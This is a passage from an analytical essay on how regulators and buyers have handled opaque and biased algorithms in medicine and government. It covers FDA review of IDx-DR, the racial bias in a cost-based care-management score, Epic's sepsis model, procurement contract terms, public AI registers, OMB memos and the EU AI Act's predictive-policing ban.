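Only the fourth criterion concerns opacity. Suppose a company sells a program that advises doctors which pneumonia patients to admit. If the program shows how the patient's age, temperature and blood pressure led to the advice, and cites the guideline it follows, a doctor can check it and the company doesn't need FDA review. A neural network that gives the same advice without reasons fails the fourth criterion and counts as a device. FDA then asks whether it is safe and works well enough for its stated purpose. If the evidence is good, the company can sell the network even though it doesn't explain its advice.

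Under section 3060, an opaque system can still be used, but it must first be reviewed and approved. This is a much weaker constraint than the ban the AI Now Institute later requested. Software that reads X-rays fails the first criterion, so it needs FDA review no matter how well its results are explained.

The statute didn't specify how much of a program's workings a doctor must be able to see. FDA Law Blog's *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation of Stand Alone* (2017) argued that doctors surely didn't need to understand the code, but should be able to discern the clinical basis of a recommendation. The fourth criterion also depends on the maker's intentions, so a program would still be exempt even though a doctor might accept every recommendation without looking at the reasons.

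The law was enacted on 13 December 2016, according to the FDA. That was four months before Knight's article on Deep Patient and ten months before AI Now's recommendation, so neither can have caused it. Caruana's pneumonia paper and Pasquale's book came out in 2015, early enough to have had some influence on it, but members of Congress had been introducing bills to limit software regulation since 2013. The pressure for the law also came from companies that wanted less review, which was the opposite of what the critics wanted.

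The industry had its own argument for the fourth criterion. In Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software*, the lawyer Bradley Merrill Thompson called it a "common-sense notion" that the law should treat software differently if a physician can double-check its advice. Lawmakers seem to have drawn a distinction the critics would have recognised, but for a different purpose.

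### The trial of IDx-DR

IDx-DR was the first big test of the device route. The program looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. Early treatment can save sight, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye exams as often as doctors recommend. With IDx-DR, staff at an ordinary clinic can photograph a patient's eyes and get an answer in the same visit. Because the program analyses images, it could not qualify for the exemption.

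The software takes two photographs of each eye and first checks that they are clear enough. Separate detectors, most of them neural networks, then look for signs of disease such as bleeding, fatty deposits and tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another learned model combines their findings. No clinician has to interpret the photographs. The doctor sees one of two instructions, either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to rescreen in 12 months (Retinal Physician, *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*).

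*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reported how well the software worked in 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy, enrolled at 10 primary care sites between January and July 2017. The camera operators had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes and scanned the thickness of the retina. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these images without seeing the software's results. IDx, which makes the software, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the program beforehand and kept the company away from it until the data were final.

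The researchers could fully analyse 819 people.

| | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software said refer | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software said rescreen later | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| **Total** | **198** | **621** | **819** |

The software detected the disease in 173 of the 198 people who had it (a sensitivity of 87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (a specificity of 89.5%). Planned statistical adjustments, including one for recruiting extra high-risk patients, changed sensitivity to 87.2% and specificity to 90.7%. Of the people the software referred, 73% had the disease.

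Both results beat the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the company had discussed with FDA beforehand. Sensitivity beat its target only narrowly, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. The formal statistical test only required showing that sensitivity was above 75%. But the software caught 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. In earlier studies that used the same grading scale, eye doctors examining patients directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%.

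### Why FDA did not ask for explanations

The FDA authorised IDx-DR on 11 April 2018, three months after the company applied. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to make a diagnostic decision without a clinician interpreting the image.

The agency also created a new class of device, with rules that later products of the same kind must meet. *Title 21* of the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, requires a manufacturer to give a full technical description of its algorithms. The manufacturer must also report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values with confidence intervals, test the device under realistic conditions, train its users and have a protocol for deciding which later changes could affect safety. The label must summarise the test results and describe the patients in the trial. A doctor can therefore learn how often the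 device is right about people like those in the trial, but the rules don't require it to explain why it referred a particular patient.

The FDA's decision summary, available as Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, shows why the agency was comfortable approving the software on its performance. If the software wrongly refers someone, an eye specialist examines them, which should happen once a year anyway. If it wrongly clears someone, the disease usually progresses slowly and the next screening may catch it. Sending home an asthmatic with pneumonia is much harder to undo. The trial also compared the software with a reliable standard, expert readings of better pictures.

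IDx-DR was only partly a black box. Its detectors look for the same signs that a specialist would, and the FDA seems to favor this design in its summary. But the agency did not require it of later products, and the source code remained private. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* notes that the manufacturer also accepts contractual liability instead of leaving it with the doctor, which is a less common safeguard.

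Good results in one trial don't guarantee the same results elsewhere. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a test on photographs from a Dutch diabetes program, in which the same software, used on the same patients, had a sensitivity of 91% under one grading standard and 68% under another. The only difference was the definition of disease requiring referral.

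The trial had begun before the best-known warnings of 2017, and the FDA's summary does not discuss the black-box debate. The agency's approach was close to what the dissenters in that debate wanted. The cardiologist Eric Topol took a similar view in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, saying that if trials validate such models, there is every reason to use them, even if doctors have no idea why they work. Isaac Kohane, a physician and bioinformatician at Harvard, told the magazine his biggest concern was that no one really knew how well the new models worked. By then hospitals were using prediction software on millions of patients, and much of it had not been through a trial like IDx-DR's.

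### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American health systems offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to patients with complex needs. Places in these programs are expensive, so the health systems use risk scores to choose which patients to enroll. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year.

In October 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* in *Science*, a study of one of the most widely used patient-scoring algorithms. They had the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for its program if their scores were in the top 3%. It referred anyone above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who decided whether they would benefit from the program.

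Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

The reason was the algorithm's label, the outcome it had learned to predict. The maker wanted to find people who would need a lot of care, and used their total medical costs in the following year as a stand-in. Costs are easy to measure, and sicker people usually cost more. But black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because of barriers to getting care and differences in how doctors treated them. An accurate forecast of cost therefore ranked a black patient below an equally sick white one, even though the algorithm did not use race as an input.

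Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect by simulation. They replaced white patients just above the threshold with black patients just below it who had more chronic conditions, until patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That is the study's most quoted result, but it describes an ideal, not the output of a working replacement. The researchers also trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only the label between them. The table shows who was in each model's top 3%.

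| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of black patients. It also made the forecast of total cost less accurate, which might matter to a health system trying to save money.

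After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which they did not name but news reports identified as Optum. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and confirmed the problem, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

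This is an unusually good response to outside criticism, but it is less clear how much changed in practice. Obermeyer and colleagues said they were working with the company, unpaid, to put the improvement into a future version, and their article doesn't report that any hospital had started using one. On the five-step test, the warning reached the company, which agreed to act, but the article doesn't cover the fourth and fifth steps.

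The earlier warnings had some influence on the research. The article opens with growing concern about biased algorithms, and its first reference is ProPublica's COMPAS investigation. Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author, had worked on the 2016 proof that different measures of fairness conflict.

### Epic's sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection and a leading cause of death in hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to know which patients are about to develop it. Epic Systems sells the electronic records software used by 56% of US hospitals and health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic developed a model that used patients' records to calculate their risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. It built and tested the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health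 systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside test of the model in 2021. It covered 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 stays in the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays. The researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, which happened in 6,971 stays, or 18%. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

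| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| **Total** | **2,552** | **35,903** | **38,455** |

The model detected 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. They would have had to check 109 patients to find one case that would begin within the next four hours.

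Even the 843 correct alerts overstate the benefit, because doctors had often noticed the problem already. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays in which the alarm went off. Staff who get so many unhelpful alerts may well start ignoring them.

Epic's sepsis prediction tool had an AUC of 0.63 in the Michigan study, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that the two sides defined sepsis differently and that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise about what sepsis was and when it began. The Michigan definition used clinical criteria as well as codes.

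### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic disputed the findings, saying that its model had helped save lives and pointing to a study at Prisma Health, a hospital system in South Carolina. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic also objected to the threshold and thought a higher one, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses.

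A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it would still have missed the 1,709 patients the model missed at a threshold of 6, and probably others. The choice of 6 was also fair, since two county emergency departments that later tested the model used the same threshold on Epic's recommendation. In those departments, the typical alert came no earlier than the sepsis.

Epic had a stronger argument if it meant that Michigan's results might not apply everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside tests ranged from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83, as good as Epic's best figure. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several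 illnesses. A hospital could not know how well the model would work there without testing it on its own patients.

In November 2022, about 17 months after the Michigan study, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, two of the main changes were a switch from Epic's billing-code definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3, an international clinical standard, and training on each hospital's own records. The new version was also a different kind of model, made of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

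Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions of the model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The AUC rose from 0.65–0.84 with the first version to 0.82–0.92 with the second. False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. The new version also can't score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, and at Michigan this excluded 30% of sepsis cases from the test.

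The changes address several of the outside researchers' criticisms, and their timing is consistent with a response to them, so the criticism probably helped. But Epic might have updated the model anyway, because it was trained on data from 2013 to 2015.

### Secrecy, complexity or missing validation

Complexity did not cause either failure. The first Epic model was a penalized logistic regression, closely related to the readable model that the pneumonia researchers had chosen in the 1990s. The penalty keeps the weights small so that the model doesn't fit the training data too closely. The second version is much harder to read and works better, though the new definition and local training may account for most of the improvement. Someone who read every weight in the care-management algorithm might have found nothing wrong, because the weights predicted cost well.

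Secrecy did more harm, mainly by delaying the discovery of flaws. Obermeyer and colleagues complained that researchers usually have to study commercial algorithms from outside. Their team could find the cause in this case only because they had the label as well as the scores. A published list of the Epic model's inputs might have raised suspicion early. Wong and colleagues note that the first version used antibiotics as a predictor, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already.

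But secrecy can't be the whole explanation. IDx also kept its code private, and its product passed a demanding trial. The cost label wasn't much of a secret within the industry either. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries compared how well ten widely used tools, including the one that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, predicted costs. That outside evaluation measured the wrong thing, and nobody had publicly checked whether equally sick patients of different races got equal scores.

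The main failure with Epic's model was a lack of validation. Any hospital that used it could have compared past scores with patients' outcomes, as Michigan did, but Wong and colleagues say that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without doing so. Epic's own testing used a definition of sepsis that the Michigan researchers thought had little clinical meaning, so the problem was also partly in how sepsis cases were labelled.

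Neither product had to pass an FDA trial before hospitals used it. In section 3060, Congress had also exempted administrative software, including tools that manage the health of whole populations or predict the use of care from past claims, which roughly describes the care-management algorithm. It was less clear whether Epic's model was exempt. The FDA did not finalise its guidance on the decision-support criteria until 2022, and hospitals used the model without FDA clearance in the meantime.

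The exemption for decision support assumes that a professional who can check a recommendation will catch its mistakes. Obermeyer and colleagues' study offers some evidence on this, because doctors at the hospital received information about each referred patient and made their own decisions. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had enrolled people at random among those with similar scores. The difference is small enough to be chance. The doctors could see how ill each patient was, but perhaps not that the score systematically ranked black patients too low, since that pattern appears only across thousands of records.

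Hospitals have been slow to replace the first sepsis model. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 healthcare organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

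## Conditions on buying and registering government AI, 2020 to 2026

Chicago's police had no copy of the algorithm they used to score people, and hospitals commonly adopted prediction tools without testing them on their own patients. A public body can guard against both problems without a new law by requiring documents, test results and access for auditors in the contract. Because the supplier agrees to give up some of its trade secrecy, nobody has to persuade a court that the secrecy was unjustified. If the supplier later withholds what it promised, the buyer can demand compensation or end the contract.

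The people a system scores usually can't enforce its purchase contract, because they didn't sign it. Enforcement therefore depends largely on the buyer, and an agency that isn't interested in how its software works won't use its right to call in an auditor.

### Amsterdam's standard terms

Amsterdam began working on standard terms for buying algorithms in late 2019. According to *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems*, the city wanted to turn the many published ethics guidelines into something practical. A Dutch tender file contains a draft of the terms, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de AI* ("AI" here is the Dutch abbreviation for the city's general purchasing conditions). The terms apply to software that the city uses in decisions about people or in enforcement and fraud investigations. They cover any such software, including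 points formulas and neural networks, that uses data analysis, statistics or self-learning logic to make predictions, decisions or recommendations.

| The supplier must provide | What this includes | What the city can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural transparency | Purpose, design choices, assumptions, types of data, known risks | Publish it, for example in a register |
| Technical transparency | Source code, specifications, training data, reasons for choosing the model, performance | Use it for an audit, keep trade secrets confidential and destroy them afterwards |
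| Explainability | The main factors behind a particular result, and what would have changed it | Share it with the person affected, or publish it |

These terms let auditors see trade secrets without making them public, much as Pasquale had proposed. A supplier that doesn't want to give the city its source code can give it to an independent auditor instead, but must pay any extra cost. The city can order one audit a year, interview the supplier's staff and visit its offices. It can publish the auditor's conclusions even if that conflicts with its promise of confidentiality. A supplier that doesn't fix the defects by the audit report's deadline is in default.

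The explanation clause is stricter. Suppose the city buys a neural network to detect benefit fraud, and it flags a woman who has moved house twice in a year. If she objects, the supplier must help the city tell her which facts mattered most and which changes would have cleared her. It must also supply the technical information she needs to challenge the decision in court. During the contract these duties are "resultaatsverplichtingen", or obligations of result, so a supplier that tries to explain the output and fails is still in breach. Canada's directive also requires reasons for many refusals, but it makes the department responsible for them, whereas Amsterdam puts the duty on the company that knows the model. The supplier could still use a second program to generate explanations, and the terms set no standard for how faithful these must be to the model.

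Other Dutch cities have used the terms. Gemeente Bergen op Zoom's *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de inkoopvoorwaarden voor verantwoord gebruik van Algoritmische toepassingen* (2025), also from a tender file, repeats most of them almost word for word. The city added a risk questionnaire. If the answers suggest that a system could harm fundamental rights, the supplier must cooperate with a human rights assessment and adopt the safeguards the city thinks advisable.

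The tender files show that cities put these demands to real suppliers, but not that any supplier handed over its code or that any city turned one down for refusing. A published audit would be better evidence, but the terms allow cities to publish one without requiring it. Cities can leave even simple paperwork incomplete. In the Dutch national register, the Municipality of Amsterdam lists an "impactful" algorithm as in use, but its impact assessment entry reads "Field not filled in".

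### The European model clauses

The Procurement of AI Community used Amsterdam's terms as the starting point for its *Draft EU Clauses* (2023). The document dates those terms to 2018, but this seems too early because Amsterdam's draft refers to purchasing conditions that the city registered in May 2020. After the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, the group updated the clauses, with a full version for high-risk systems (broadly, those used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act) and a lighter version for other systems.

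Under the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a supplier must test its system before delivery against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The system must keep logs, and its documentation must be detailed enough for the buyer or an outsider to check whether the system meets the contract's requirements. The buyer can order an audit once a year or after a substantial modification, and the supplier must provide all the information the buyer requires for it.

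The European version is more detailed than Amsterdam's but does less to reduce opacity. The duty to help explain individual decisions, the only clause that expressly mentions source code, and the buyer's right to publish information in a register are all optional. The supplier decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and carries out the conformity assessment itself.

Buyers also have to write some of the most important terms themselves. The annex on accuracy contains only the instruction "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells predicts that buyers hoping for "plug and play" guidance will be disappointed, and calls for a library of ready-made options for the annexes. He also argues that the lack of other regulation makes purchasing officials act as a "regulatory gatekeeper", which they can't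 do effectively.

His criticism seems fair. If hospitals often failed to test software properly, a small town's purchasing office is unlikely to know what error rate to demand from a fraud detector. Still, even an incomplete template probably gives that office more than a supplier's standard contract would. The clauses are voluntary, and the Commission calls them a working document, not its official position.

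### Britain's algorithm records

The British government started with disclosure, publishing the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. Public bodies use this form to describe their algorithmic tools, including those they buy. The first part is a plain-language summary, and the second gives details for experts. *Designing transparency for government AI* cites a series of scandals to explain why the standard was needed. One was the algorithm that estimated British pupils' grades in 2020, after the pandemic cancelled exams, and favoured those at private schools. Another was Robodebt, an Australian scheme that billed people for welfare debts they did not owe. The American warnings of 2015 to 2017 may have contributed, but these scandals explain the standard more directly.

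Few public bodies used the form while it was voluntary. In February 2024 the government said it would require central departments to use it. That November *The Guardian* reported that the register had only nine records and that no department had added one since the announcement. A parliamentary committee counted 33 records in January 2025. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, which dates the requirement to 2025.

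The deadline probably led to more published records than the announcement did. The government promised to publish records, by the end of 2025, for every relevant tool its departments had identified as of March that year, and it reports that it did so. But departments identified the tools themselves, and the promise did not cover their associated public bodies, so the 125 records could account for nearly all the tools that should be listed or only a fraction of them.

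The requirement covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. Organisations can withhold sensitive information, for example on national security grounds. Only central departments and arm's-length bodies must file records, so the requirement doesn't cover police forces, though Hampshire and Thames Valley police volunteered a record of a tool for assessing the risk of domestic abuse during the pilot. Durham had stopped using HART more than a year before the standard existed, but another force could start using a similar model today without registering it.

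### The American inventories

In December 2020, President Trump ordered federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year, and Congress later made this a legal requirement. Stanford researchers reported in 2022 that roughly half or more of the agencies they examined had not filed a list. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 lists.

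| Inventory | Agencies | Uses reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, first count | 37 | 1,757 |
| 2024, later count | 41 | about 2,133 |
| 2025 | 56 | 3,611 |

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports growth of 105% by comparing the latest total with the first 2024 count. Growth is 69% when measured from the later 2024 count, given in ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. Neither figure is a good measure of how much more AI agencies were using. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the increase since the later count. Its spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that NASA had begun reporting research projects it used to leave out. The total also excludes the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community.

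Some agencies' AI inventories are still incomplete. The Small Business Administration, which lends to small firms, published its first inventory in March 2026. Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, reports that the agency's inspector general later found that it omitted a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The agency had signed a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir in January for a fraud prevention pilot. American business owners could not have learned about the fraud detector from the inventory, though it might concern them more than most of the 3,611 uses that agencies did report.

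### Test it or stop using it

In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, went beyond disclosure. In memorandum M-24-10, it told agencies to adopt minimum practices by 1 December 2024 for AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. This was the closest the federal government had come to AI Now's 2017 demand, or at least to the weaker version that accepted testing and review. Agencies could still use a model nobody could explain if it had passed the required checks.

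At least one early critic, the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, helped shape the Biden administration's AI rules while working at the White House. She had previously co-written a 2017 paper on feedback loops in predictive policing. Her involvement is better evidence of influence than a footnote would be, although she was one of many people involved.

The Trump administration replaced the memo with M-25-21 in April 2025 but kept much of it.

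| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | Renamed and merged as "high-impact" |
| Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, staff training and human oversight | Required | Kept |
| Human review or appeal | Required for rights-impacting systems | Kept |
| Specific duties to assess and reduce discrimination | Required for rights-impacting systems | Dropped |
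| Notice to people harmed by a decision | Required for rights-impacting systems | Dropped |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| If a system doesn't comply | Stop using it, unless it has an extension or waiver | Stop using it, unless it has a waiver |

Dropping the notice weakens the right to appeal, because someone who doesn't know software flagged them has little reason to ask for a review. The earlier memo also required agencies to let people opt out of some systems where practicable. According to Mondaq's *White House memorandum elaborates on prior executive order*, the new memo includes a similar choice only as a condition for exempting small pilot programs from the practices.

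A companion memo, M-24-18, covered how agencies buy AI and called for contracts that gave them the documentation and testing rights they needed to follow the minimum practices. It applied to new solicitations from 23 March 2025, but the administration replaced it eleven days later, so it cannot have affected many purchases. Its replacement, M-25-22, kept the general approach, including protections against dependence on one supplier and limits on training commercial models with government data. It dropped special provisions on buying biometric systems such as facial recognition and added a preference for American AI.

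### What happened at the deadlines

Few systems had to meet the first deadline. MeriTalk's *Feds double AI use cases in 2024 to 1700* reports that 206 of the 227 rights- or safety-impacting uses in the 2024 inventory (91%) received extensions of up to a year. Agencies most often asked for more time to arrange independent evaluations, reduce emerging risks and complete impact assessments. Before those extensions ran out, M-25-21 gave every agency until April 2026, so agencies had two years in total to prepare for largely the same practices.

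FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* gives the best account of the second deadline. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and compared their inventories before and after the deadline.

| Agency | What it reported or changed |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
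| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued any use that didn't comply, but named none |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot, though a spokesperson said it had decommissioned nothing |
| NASA | Said it had removed non-compliant uses; its one high-impact use still lacked an independent review |
| Energy | Relabelled two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; its remaining high-impact use didn't yet meet every requirement |
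| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no update |

The four changes at Veterans Affairs are the clearest sign that the rule affected use, but they are weak evidence because agencies retire AI tools for many reasons. About 9% of all the uses in the 2025 inventory had ended. We would need to know what the four tools were and whether they had failed a required test before crediting the memo. The Labor Department tied its decision directly to the rule but didn't name what it stopped, so nobody can check.

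Most of the other changes were to forms. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, and its 90 uses include software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. Filling in a blank field on testing is an improvement, but it doesn't show whether the test was any good. The 2025 inventory also gave less detail about the department's risk management than the previous one, and Friedler told FedScoop that this had made her less confident that the department was being careful. None of the changes FedScoop described involved cancelling a contract or choosing a different product.

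The original warnings apply most to several of the agencies that posted no update. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by their faces. The Justice Department reported more than 300 uses of AI, and Health and Human Services reported more than any other agency. Without an update, outsiders can't tell whether an agency followed the rules.

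### Waivers and the "principal basis" test

Agencies rarely waived the required practices. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work, and the agency must disclose the waiver. FedScoop identified only one waiver in use, for an Energy Department tool that searches documents at Los Alamos. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need to follow the practice anyway.

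Relabelling a system was easier, because under both memos a system generally needed the minimum practices only if its output was a "principal basis" for a significant decision or action. The 2025 inventory lists 110 uses that were presumed high-impact under OMB's rules but that agencies decided were not, and about 430 that kept the label. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies had justified this by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Friedler thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision at all.

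The loan-fraud pilot shows how loosely an agency can interpret the phrase. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but managers at the Small Business Administration disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. They could argue that a human investigator would make the final decision, but the investigator might never have opened the file without the flag. The agency accepted the inspector general's recommendation to improve how it identifies high-impact uses.

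Hiring may be going the same way. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) told agencies that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably wasn't high-impact, according to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026). If an agency decides that a use presumed to be high-impact doesn't meet the definition, it must document that decision for its chief AI officer, according to OPM's *Use of artificial intelligence in the federal hiring process*. New York's hiring law leaves much the same judgement to employers.

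### A federal contract clause for language models

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the government's purchasing, turned some of these ideas into contract terms with a clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government can test a supplier's language model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and can suspend its use at any time. Suppliers have seven days to report a material change that makes the model substantially more biased, less safe or less accurate. The clause also overrides conflicting terms in the supplier's own agreements, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

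The clause gives buyers real powers, but it stems more from recent politics and worries about government data than from the early warnings. A 2025 executive order against "woke AI" required agencies to buy only models that followed "unbiased AI principles". After suppliers and civil liberties groups objected, GSA removed most references to those principles, but suppliers must still provide related documentation and testing methods on request. The government can also test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but worried that officials could use this phrase to reject suppliers over content they disliked (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*).

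Suppliers also gained an exemption for trade secrets from the documentation duties in the June draft, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Amsterdam's terms instead give auditors the trade secrets, which must stay confidential. The federal clause applies only to products in which a language model is a material feature, so it would not give these testing rights to an agency buying a conventional risk score like COMPAS.

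## The EU AI Act and police algorithms, 2021 to 2026

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, binds everyone who sells or uses the systems it covers in the EU, including police forces, whereas a purchasing contract binds only the buyer and the supplier. The Act bans some predictions of who will commit a crime and requires documentation, oversight and explanation for much other police software. The ban has applied since February 2025. The other requirements were due to start in August 2026, but six days before the deadline the EU postponed them to December 2027.

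### Opacity in the drafting

In April 2019 a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published the voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group accepted that people cannot always explain why a model gave a particular output. For such "black box" algorithms, it suggested alternatives such as audits and records that let someone trace a result.

In February 2020, two weeks after a Dutch court struck down the SyRI fraud-detection system, the European Commission published a white paper arguing that opacity could make it hard to check whether an AI system obeyed existing law, and therefore hard to enforce that law. The white paper also warned of bias in predictions of reoffending, but it cited a study of juvenile justice in Catalonia, not ProPublica's work on COMPAS. The American dispute over COMPAS had helped to start that line of research, so its influence on the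 white paper was at best indirect.

In April 2021, the Commission proposed classing police tools that score individuals as high-risk systems, allowed if they met extra requirements. The reason given in the final law, as reproduced on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, is that defendants' rights could suffer where police systems are "not sufficiently transparent, explainable and documented". Those three failings correspond closely to secrecy, complexity and missing records.

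The 2021 proposal did not ban crime prediction. In March 2022 the campaign groups Fair Trials and European Digital Rights, with more than 40 other organisations, called for a ban, and the European Parliament's lead negotiators put one in their draft the following month. Parliament voted for it in June 2023. The national governments' version did not include it, and the compromise reached that December banned only predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. This sequence is good evidence that campaigners got the ban into the law. But their main arguments were discrimination and the presumption of innocence rather than opacity, and the ban applies equally to models that anyone can read.

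### Three tests of the ban

Article 5(1)(d) of the Act prohibits selling or using an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence, based solely on profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour or movements. *Recital 42* gives nationality, place of residence, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of these characteristics.

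The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, gives the example of a police force that trains a model to predict terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, car and marital status, and assumes the system is illegal. It also describes a tool that rates children as more dangerous because a sibling or friend has a high rating. The first Chicago list was similar in that it scored people based on who had been arrested with them. A European version would probably be illegal if it predicted who would shoot someone, but the ban would not apply if it predicted only who would be shot, because being a victim is not an offence.

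Scores that use a criminal record are harder to classify. The European Commission says that other elements can take a system outside the ban if they are "real, substantial and meaningful", which leaves much open to dispute. The Act's high-risk list includes police tools that assess past criminal behaviour, so a score like COMPAS would probably be legal, with conditions. The points formula behind the Los Angeles list might fall outside the Act altogether, because the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Canada's directive would cover that formula.

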